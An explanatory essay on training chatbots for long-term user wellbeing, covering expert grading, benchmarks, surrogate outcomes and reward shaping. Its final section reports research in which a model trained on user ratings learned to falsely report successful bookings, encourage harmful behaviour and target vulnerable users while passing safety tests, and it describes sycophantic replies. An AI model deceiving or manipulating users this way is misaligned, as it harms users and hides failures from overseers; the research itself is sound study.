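OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company worked with over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, to build criteria for evaluating long, complex conversations. The post also says that when someone asks about a personal dilemma, such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer.

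By October, more than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists had contributed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies, while others analysed or rated the model's replies or gave general advice. The company compiled detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to teach the model and measure its progress.

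| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, graded by clinicians | Replies that complied, in automated tests | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after | about 80% |

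The automated results look better than the clinicians' on every topic. On emotional reliance, non-compliant replies fell by 94% in the automated tests, from 50% to 3%, while clinicians found a 42% drop. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. But a company that tests a model against the guidelines it was trained on should expect flattering results. The clinicians' grades are the better evidence, and they imply that about half or more of the undesired replies remained in these deliberately difficult conversations.

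Clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't report kappa or the share of replies the clinicians called undesirable.

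### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader attempt to turn expert opinion into scores. A team led by the MIT Media Lab collected criteria from specialists and existing tests and converted them into 809 metrics. Each metric describes a behaviour labelled desirable or harmful, and a chatbot passes by showing the desirable behaviour or avoiding the harmful one.

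The team wrote three scenarios for each metric and adapted each for a teenager and an adult, which made 4,854 conversations per chatbot and 48,540 across the ten chatbots tested. Another model played the user for up to six turns, with hidden instructions to draw out a failure. The judge then read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers did not tell the judge whether they considered the behaviour good or bad, which made it harder for the judge to mark a chatbot down merely because of a poor overall impression of the conversation.

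The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests and often did students' work for them. They passed a metric about not prompting the user to continue the conversation only 1.7% of the time. These rates don't show how often the problems arise in ordinary use, since the simulated users were trying to cause them.

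To check the judge, 19 outside experts graded samples of the conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667, meaning it got two-thirds of the way from chance agreement (about 50%) to perfect agreement. Only 36 cases, covering four metrics, had grades from several experts. If the 83.3% means 30 of those 36, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. On the same four metrics, pairs of experts agreed only 44–73% of the time. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's because it cancels out some individual quirks.

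When the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, graded 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 82.5% of them. Luna was also one of the ten chatbots in the test and came second, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so a judge from another company should grade the same transcripts before anyone relies on the ranking. All ten chatbots failed every time on seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suspect that the criteria or the judge may be partly at fault.

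Judges do better when the criteria cover a single, well-defined risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) applied five criteria to 90 simulated conversations and reported agreement of 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covered a wider range of mental health risks, and its judge's scores correlated at only 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians. But the clinicians' scores correlated even less with one another, at 0.41.

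A judge can also be too generous and still be useful for training. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a judge gave one model's replies 6.65 out of 7 for overall quality, while 11 mental health professionals gave them 5.30, but the judge and the professionals ranked the models in the same order. Adding the same amount to every reply's reward doesn't change what a model learns, because training depends on the differences between replies. But a judge that scores everything near 7 has little room to score a better reply higher than a good one.

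### What a user may not notice

Users can't report a harm they don't perceive. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened person believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. That person may rate a reply higher if it confirms the belief, and may keep doing so for weeks, whereas a psychiatrist can recognise the danger immediately.

The harm may also be subtle. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had given them unwanted advice about a problem at work. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A user annoyed with their sister might enjoy hearing this, and neither a thumbs-up nor a survey the next day would show that it had made her seem less worth calling.

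Specialists may also know whether advice will work. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested chatbot advice on technology-based abuse, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. Participants did not rate replies experts considered perfect significantly higher than flawed ones. Experts called only 22 replies perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a person who follows clear, confident but incomplete instructions for removing spyware may not find out that some of it remains.

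Written criteria can also turn a vague worry, like that of OpenAI's testers in April 2025, into a measurement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Specialists often disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every point on the scales and practised together for 90 minutes first. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities rated, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. Disagreement was greatest for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could be most dangerous,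 and smallest for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and passed most replies that avoided it. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C paid most attention to culture and circumstances, and wanted chatbots to say explicitly that they were AI and not professionals. Few chatbots did, so C scored 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. Replies that A scored 4 on that quality almost always got a 2 from C.

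A developer might average these ratings, but Jafari and colleagues point out that the average may not reflect any psychiatrist's view. Training on the average could also have odd effects. If adding "I'm an AI, not a professional" raised C's rating from 2 to 5 and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by a full point. The chatbot might then learn to add the sentence to every reply, even when B would expect it to drive the person away.

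More practice may not resolve the disagreement between experts. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* still disagreed after two rounds of calibration covering 30 conversations. The suicide-risk results suggest that narrower criteria help, but a reply can meet a narrow criterion and still be bad advice. A developer could keep the experts' scores separate and trust them most where they agree. Jafari and colleagues favour this approach over forcing a consensus.

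The choice of profession also matters, because clinicians work with people who are ill and may reasonably prefer a needless warning to a missed emergency. Most chatbot users are not in crisis. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a system detected 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000. If the chatbot followed crisis guidelines with every flagged user, about seven in eight of those users would have shown no such signs.

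Clinicians reading a transcript also know very little about the user. Expert C complained about not knowing how isolated users were, whom they could consult or what they would do next. In the example of the short text messages, if the boyfriend works nights in a hospital, he is probably just tired and reply A would be right. If he is controlling and punishes her with silence, encouraging her to see things from his side could harm her, but it would still earn points on the second criterion. A user's own rating reflects at least some of these facts, even if she never mentions them to the chatbot.

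### Do higher scores mean better outcomes?

None of the agreement figures show that users do better when a chatbot scores higher. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that passing a metric about supporting independence doesn't show that anyone became more independent. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether expert scores for ordinary chatbot conversations predict how users fare weeks later.

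Research on human therapy gives reason to doubt that expert ratings predict wellbeing. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* compared ratings of therapists with their patients' progress. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thinking and acting, and has a detailed account of what a good therapist does. Yet ratings of therapists' competence did not help predict patients' progress, and ratings of how closely they followed the method had a negligible relationship with it (0.03 standard deviations). Trained therapists may all have been good enough that the remaining differences between them did not matter. Chatbots vary more, and some of their replies are plainly dangerous, so expert scores may predict harm from the worst replies better than benefit from the best.

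In experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship or less satisfied with their social contact. These results suggest that keeping support separate from endorsement is a sensible criterion. The experiments don't show whether leaving ambiguity open or inviting another perspective helps.

Testing those criteria would require randomly assigning people to chatbots and following them up. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* used part of this design, randomly assigning people to an AI companion that offered either reassurance or help with naming and rethinking their feelings. Coders who did not know the participants' outcomes checked whether each transcript contained the intended elements, and the researchers measured emotion regulation and reliance on the AI. But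 they used mild emotional material and measured reliance only in the short term, so the study can't show the effects of seeking reassurance every evening for a month.

A developer already running a wellbeing trial could add the missing test with fairly little extra work. It could train two versions of the chatbot that differ mainly in their expert scores, randomly assign users to them, and see whether the higher-scoring version leads to less regret or loneliness.

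### The paternalism objection

Even if expert scores did predict better outcomes, some people would object to training on them. Suppose the woman worried about her boyfriend reads reply B and says that she wanted something like reply A. A chatbot trained on expert judgment may keep giving her replies like B because psychologists think they are better for her. The objection has four premises:

1. Training on expert judgment makes a chatbot favour some replies that its users would reject.
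2. What is good for a person in love, work or friendship depends partly on her own values, over which specialists have no authority.
3. The developer chooses the specialists, the criteria and the weights, and applies them to millions of people who had no say.
4. Steering a competent adult for her own good, against her wishes and without her consent, requires more justification than an expert's belief that it will help.

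If these claims are true, training on expert judgment can wrong people even when it benefits them. This objection applies even if the experts are right, so better evidence about outcomes would not remove it.

Experts could write criteria that reward a chatbot for writing the hot-sauce seller's resignation letter and adding that forty bottles a month won't cover his rent, which is information he can ignore. They could also reward it for refusing to write the letter until he has saved six months' rent, which makes the decision for him. The objection to steering users is much stronger against the second approach. It is weaker where the matter is mainly factual, as with spyware, or where someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh the choice. It applies most clearly to ordinary adults making ordinary decisions, who are also the main audience for the wellbeing mode that Anderson and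 colleagues propose.

Anderson and colleagues compare a good chatbot to a parent who won't always hand over candy, a therapist who questions a client's story, and a mentor who criticises a bad idea. The parent comparison helps their critics, since parents have authority over young children that a software company doesn't have over its customers. The mentor is a better comparison, because adults choose their mentors, hear their reasons and can ignore their advice. Anderson and colleagues rely on the same three features in their replies to the objection.

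User choice addresses the complaint about consent, because people would opt into the wellbeing mode and choose the chatbot's role. But a person who picks "coach" hasn't agreed to every criterion behind that role and probably hasn't seen the criteria. The company also writes the labels and decides which mode appears first. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and framing can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to check both. Choice may also fail the people who most need to be challenged, since many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can pick one.

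The second reply is that the chatbot should briefly explain any disagreement, using the user's own goals or the evidence. This treats her as someone who can judge an argument. It also makes resentment less likely, since people sometimes resist advice simply because it feels heavy-handed. But a user's goals can conflict. The seller wants to be his own boss and to keep his flat, so a chatbot can justify opposite advice by choosing which goal to mention. The reason it gives may also differ from the cause of its behaviour. It might say it is concerned about his rent when training has taught it to discourage all resignations.

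Finally, users could overrule the chatbot, change the goal or leave the mode. This protects them when the chatbot openly disagrees with them, but they can't overrule an omission they don't know about. For example, if training had taught the chatbot never to suggest a trial separation, a couple would see nothing to overrule. The right to overrule also doesn't settle how often the chatbot may raise a concern again after someone has dismissed it.

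Supporters of expert judgment can also answer that immediate ratings steer people. No one asked users whether they wanted a chatbot shaped by millions of other people's clicks, and the result in April 2025 was a model that encouraged impulsive decisions. This is a good reply to anyone who considers approval-based training neutral, but it doesn't show that experts' values should replace those implied by the clicks.

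The conflict is hardest to avoid when a user asks for a verdict. In another ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user wanted help choosing between a secure but stagnant job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra offered a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure because the chatbot took over the decision. OpenAI's guidance on breaking up with a boyfriend is consistent with that judgment. Yet the user had asked for a recommendation, and a friend would probably have given one. Withholding it can protect the user's independence, but it also overrides a clear request on the assumption that the user is better off without an answer.

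Anderson and colleagues suggest letting the weights on different goals vary with the context and the role a user has chosen for the chatbot. A concierge could then recommend something directly without losing points, while a coach would first ask what mattered most. The developer would still have to decide which criteria no user can switch off. Few people would object to including the criteria on suicide, but the three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide cases.

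## Turning rare and late answers into a training reward

Suppose the hot-sauce seller talks with a chatbot ten times in three weeks and gets 20 replies each time. He then answers one survey question about how satisfied he is with the decisions he discussed. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each reply, but the developer has one number for all 200. Most of the replies were about labels and bottle suppliers, and perhaps three affected whether he resigned. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called the credit-assignment problem.

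His answer also depends on things the chatbot had no part in, such as a rainy festival weekend or a loan from his sister. If the developer released an update in the second week, his answer reflects two versions of the model. Online platforms have the same difficulty, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Engineers often keep changing a feature during a long experiment, so the result reflects a sequence of versions rather than the final one alone.

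The simplest approach is to give all 200 replies the same score and rely on a large number of users. The kinds of reply that lead to good outcomes will then get higher scores on average, even though most individual replies get credit or blame they don't deserve. This works only if the chatbot varies its replies at random. If it is candid mainly with people whose plans are already failing, candour will look harmful. It also takes many answers, because a single reply will often have an effect of only about 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 answers per group.

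Anderson and colleagues warn that the later outcomes arrive, the more training relies on whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval. They describe three kinds of signal that could counter this but differ widely in cost.

### From single replies to whole conversations

The easiest method is to have a judge model score each reply on behaviours that psychology links to wellbeing. The developer then doesn't have to wait for a late answer or divide credit for it among earlier replies, but the score relies on a theory about what helps people rather than a measured outcome.

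A value model, which takes more work to build, predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from only part of it. To train one, a developer collects conversations with known outcomes, cuts each off at several points, and has the model predict the outcome from what came before the cut. The model can then estimate the outcome of a new conversation after every reply, and the developer can use the change in the estimate as that reply's score. For the woman worried about her boyfriend's short texts, the model might start with a 0.50 chance that she will feel clearer in three weeks. If the chatbot reassures her and the estimate falls to 0.46, that reply scores −0.04. If it instead suggests talking to him on Saturday and the estimate rises to 0.58, that reply scores +0.08.

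The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their later outcomes. A conversation that left someone with less regret would rank above one that left someone wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer could use the same Bradley–Terry formula as for single replies, scoring each conversation as the sum of its replies' scores. Nobody has to judge the replies one by one, but the developer needs a later outcome for both conversations. The two users' circumstances also have to be comparable. A seller with a year's savings will probably regret resigning less than one with two months' rent, whatever the chatbot told them.

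Developers still have to choose the goal, whichever of these methods they use. A value model trained to predict return visits would help a chatbot learn to bring people back just as efficiently as one trained to predict regret would help it learn to reduce regret.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may not want to wait months for the result, and could instead use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction, and under what conditions that prediction is correct.

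Their method uses two sets of data. The historical set contains people's background characteristics X, their early measurements S and their late outcome Y. The second set comes from an experiment in which the late outcome hasn't arrived yet. The surrogate index is the average late outcome of people in the historical set with given early measurements and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

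The developer calculates this index for everyone in the experiment. If it assigned people to versions at random, then:

Estimated long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

In the simplest linear case, the developer multiplies the change in each early measurement by that measurement's weight, estimated from historical data, and adds the results. Suppose the late outcome is satisfaction after three months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated weights are 0.2 for having checked the advice with someone else and 0.3 for the next day's rating. A more candid version of the chatbot raises the share of people who check by 0.10 and lowers the rating by 0.02. Its predicted effect on satisfaction after three months is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 = +0.014, despite the lower rating the next day.

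Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme had randomly assigned 5,445 people to training or a control group, and it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California. With the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Averaging the gain over those quarters gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's early effect faded. But the early measurements took a year and a half to become informative, and with only one quarter of data the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points.

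The method rests on three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measurements must capture the chatbot version's whole effect on the late outcome, so that knowing which version someone used adds nothing to a prediction made from their early measurements and background. This condition is called surrogacy. Third, the early measurements must predict the late outcome in the experiment the same way they did in the historical data. Athey and colleagues prove that a developer cannot test all three assumptions jointly with the two data sets alone. To do that, the developer has to wait for the late outcome in at least some experiments.

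Flattery can easily break the second and third assumptions. Suppose the only early measurement is how confident people feel about their decision when a chat ends. In past conversations, confident people were more satisfied three months later, mainly because they had sound plans, and the index gives confidence a weight of 0.3. A flattering version raises average confidence by 0.2, so the predicted effect on later satisfaction is +0.06. But nobody's plan has improved, and some people stop checking their figures, which lowers average satisfaction by 0.05. The developer would expect a benefit and launch a version that does harm.

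Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the equivalent for platforms, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on informative adverts often buy the product, but clickbait attracts clicks without creating interest in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding measurements, such as time spent on the seller's website. A chatbot developer could likewise ask people a week later whether they had worked out the costs of their plan. This should reduce the error, but flattery may still affect people in ways the developer didn't think to measure.

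Experience at the platforms is fairly encouraging. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix found that the index's early predictions agreed with two-month results about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit at two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that showed such a benefit. These figures imply that only about one test in ten showed a benefit, so never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time.

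Reversals are more common when a company changes the quality or relevance of its content, which is closer to the problem of sycophancy. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, users at first worked harder to refine their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Workshop participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an earlier measurement of the same outcome. For a chatbot, this could mean asking about regret after one week instead of eight. They expected this approach to work less well for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings, and resigning from a job is another such event. The approach did poorly in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where decisions based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue beat existing practice, but decisions based on revenue in the first one to six months showed no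 detectable improvement over it. All these companies were predicting commercial outcomes, which they record automatically. A developer predicting regret would have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

### Giving each reply its share

A surrogate index can help a developer choose between versions, but training still needs a score for each reply. The developer could add a bonus whenever a value model's estimate of the user's prospects improves, but without a penalty when the estimate worsens, the chatbot could learn to alarm people and then calm them down. Klassen (2016) recounts a similar failure with a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

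In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution, potential-based reward shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It starts with a potential, Φ(s), which gives a number to every state s. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, and the potential can be the value model's estimate. The shaped reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is:

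r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the only original reward is the survey answer, which the developer credits to the last reply. A conversation with the hot-sauce seller might go like this:

| Reply | Potential before | Potential after | Survey reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates him on his courage | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
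| Points out that forty bottles won't pay the rent | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Drafts a request for a four-day week, and the chat ends | 0.65 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

Shaping gives the second reply most of the credit, whereas without it the first two replies would have received no reward of their own. The rewards total 0.20, which is the survey answer of 0.70 minus the starting potential of 0.50.

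The total always works out this way because each potential in the middle of the conversation appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the shaping terms add up to:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on how the conversation began and is outside the chatbot's control. Every way of continuing the conversation therefore loses the same amount, so shaping does not change which policy (the chatbot's way of choosing replies) is best. Alarming someone and then calming them down earns nothing extra, because the deduction cancels the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the situation.

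A poor value model would therefore slow training down without changing its goal, whereas an accurate one could make learning much easier. However, the guarantee that the goal stays the same has conditions that a chatbot developer could easily break. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must be zero when the conversation ends. If the developer leaves the last estimate in place, it rewards the chatbot for ending conversations in ways the value model rates highly. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that developers now often keep improving their predictive models during training. If the value model changes between two replies, the estimates in the middle may no longer cancel.

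Missing answers are a bigger problem. Most people will never complete the survey, so most conversations have no final reward. The developer could train only on conversations with completed surveys, or use a predictor to estimate the missing answers. If it uses estimates, shaping will preserve the policy that is best according to the predictor, so it won't correct the predictor's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues make the related point that shaping helps with credit assignment but doesn't specify the objective.

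### Sixty days of podcast listening

Spotify uses a system that learns from a delayed outcome while much of it is still missing. When the company recommends a podcast, it wants to know on how many of the next 60 days the listener will play it. Its earlier method, from *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), ranked podcasts by multiplying two predictions:

Score = chance that the user tries the podcast × expected days of listening if they do

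If 10% of people try a podcast and those people play it on three days, it scores 0.30, which ranks it below a podcast that 4% try and play on 12 days, which scores 0.48. But the second prediction used only data from people who had discovered the podcast at least 60 days earlier, so Spotify could not tell whether people would keep playing a new podcast.

In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) treated this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. They trained a model on past listening records to learn how listening in the early days relates to listening later. For a new podcast, the model starts with a broad range of plausible values for the 60-day total and narrows it as each day's data comes in. In tests on past data, its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

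The researchers also simulated an algorithm that used only one early sign, whether people returned to the podcast the next day. For the first 60 days it did about as badly as an algorithm that learned only from full 60-day results, and unlike that algorithm, it did not improve afterward. The new method did only slightly worse than an imaginary algorithm that knew each 60-day result immediately.

Spotify then ran a two-month test on a home-page shelf of podcasts, involving hundreds of millions of users. Unlike a full bandit algorithm, the live version did not deliberately try out uncertain podcasts. Each showing of a recently released podcast led to more than 50% more days of listening over the next 60 days than under the earlier method. Across all podcasts the increase was 7%, even though people tried slightly fewer of the podcasts they saw. A company that judged the test by immediate discoveries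 would have rejected the better system. After further tests, Spotify introduced the method for all users.

A chatbot developer could use partial outcomes in the same way. It might learn in the first week whether the hot-sauce seller had resigned, in the fourth week whether he could pay his rent, and in August whether he regretted his decision. It could use the first two answers while waiting for the third. But Spotify could observe each podcast's effect on many people, with a median of 5,800 listening records per podcast, while most chatbot replies have one reader. A developer would have to group replies by what they do, such as praising a plan or questioning its costs, and hope that replies in the same group have similar effects.

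Listening over sixty days is also still a measure of use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy brief on recommendation systems, argues that predictions of long-term value need to be backed by what users say they want, and suggests checking the predictions with surveys of regret. By that standard, Spotify solved the problem of delay but didn't show that its listeners were glad they had listened more.

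### How much weight is enough

Even with a prediction of the later outcome for every reply, the developer has to combine it with the immediate rating. If w is the weight on the later score:

Reward = (1 − w) × immediate score + w × later score

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 now and 0.3 later, while a candid one scores 0.6 now and 0.7 later. The flattering reply leads by 0.3 on the immediate score and trails by 0.4 on the later one. If the later score has weight w and the immediate score has weight 1 − w, the candid reply earns the higher reward when 0.4w > 0.3(1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.43.

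This assumes that the developer knows the later scores, but in practice it has to predict most of them, and a predictor with little information gives scores close to the average. If a weak predictor shrinks the gap between the later scores to a fifth of its true size, the flattering reply gets 0.46 and the candid one 0.54. The gap is then 0.08, so w has to exceed 0.3 / 0.38, or about 0.79.

| Share of the later gap that the predictor preserves | Weight needed for the candid reply to win |
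|---|---|
| All of it | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| A fifth | 0.79 |
| A tenth | 0.88 |
| None | No weight is enough |

A fifth is only an illustration, but not an unusually pessimistic one. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers for its item-level surveys. If a predictor is well calibrated, a correlation of 0.2 means its estimates vary only a fifth as much as the real answers do. The gap between two particular replies could shrink by more or less than this, since much of the variation in answers has nothing to do with the replies.

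The developer could multiply the predictions by five to restore the gap, but this would also multiply the predictor's errors. If the predictor learned from people who were still pleased with flattery when they answered, it may give the flattering reply a higher later score than the candid one. Increasing w would then never give the candid reply the higher reward.

Two developers could truthfully say that 70% of their reward comes from long-term satisfaction. In this example, the one that predicts satisfaction accurately would train its chatbot to be candid, while the one that predicts it poorly would train its chatbot to flatter. We can therefore infer little about how ChatGPT will behave from OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, unless the company also reports how well it can predict that satisfaction.

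## Whether these signals are harder to game than immediate ratings

Even if a developer could predict users' later satisfaction perfectly and gave it most of the weight, training would favour anything that raised the satisfaction they reported, whether or not it helped them. Immediate ratings have the same weakness, so the case for replacing them depends on whether later signals are harder to raise without helping users.

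### What a chatbot can learn from clicks

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how badly training on immediate ratings can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and used the updated version in the next round.

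In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

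The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them by details of their background, even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

Such targeting is hard to see in average scores. When these users made up 2% of the users in training, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the targeting but improved the test scores. In the booking setting, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to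 visit New York in such weather.

Because the researchers wrote these weaknesses into the simulated users, the experiment can't show how common they are among real ones. But similar tactics work on people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers gave almost the same immediate ratings to a chatbot that misled them as to a more honest one.

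Users are also easier to target than paid annotators. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, but it may have a lot about the user. The same user answers a delayed survey or wellbeing questionnaire, so these later signals still allow targeting, though they may block some forms of it. A chatbot could raise its score without helping users by inflating their expectations, changing what they later value or remember, losing unhappy users before the survey reaches them, exploiting errors in a survey predictor, or pleasing an expert judge.

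### Inflating expectations

Hindsight ratings stop a chatbot from benefiting from false hopes, but only when the outcome doesn't depend on what the user believes. Suppose the hot-sauce seller asks whether his permit lets him sell at the Saturday market, and the chatbot wrongly says it does. The market manager will turn him away whatever the chatbot told him, and the seller's later rating will reflect that. If he asks whether his slogan is funny and the chatbot calls it brilliant, no such event follows. When he is surveyed a month later, he may still think the slogan is brilliant because the chatbot persuaded him.

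Most outcomes fall somewhere between the permit and the slogan. Suppose a later rating is a mix of how things turned out, F, and how the user believes they turned out, B:

Later rating = λF + (1 − λ)B

Here λ is the share of the rating that depends on the facts. If false praise raises B by 0.5 but leads to worse decisions that lower F by 0.3, the rating changes by 0.5(1 − λ) − 0.3λ. When λ is 1, the rating falls by 0.3, so training discourages the praise, but when λ is 0.5, it rises by 0.1, so training encourages it. The two effects cancel when λ is 0.625.

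Liang and colleagues' argument for hindsight applies when λ is 1, as in their shopping tests, where the product listing determined the outcome. It does not apply to whether someone feels at peace with a break-up, because that outcome is itself a state of mind.

Hindsight ratings can also reward excessive pessimism, because people often judge results against what they expected. If the chatbot had told the seller in April to expect no new customers all summer, he might be delighted with five and give it a good rating in August.

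Wellbeing questionnaires seem vulnerable to gaming because they mostly measure states of mind. They are partly protected because chatbots hardly affect the answers, as the month-long trial of warm and distant versions suggested. But this also makes the scores equally hard to raise by giving good advice.

Expert judges can penalise a false promise if they know the facts. They can check a claim about drug doses or tenancy law, but they usually can't tell whether a stranger's sauce business will succeed.

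### Changing the person who answers

Advice can change the standards a person later uses to judge it. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, live conversations about real conflicts left people surer that they had been right. The researchers also ran two experiments in which they asked 1,605 people to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour.

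In one experiment, participants who read the endorsement were 62% more convinced that they were right and 28% less willing to make amends. In the other, they were 43% more convinced and 21% less willing. The effects were smaller in the live conversations, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

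Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and often described them as objective or fair. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI reply lower, but it changed their judgment just as much. Making the tone warm rather than machine-like didn't change the effect either. The problem extends beyond experimental chatbots, since 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

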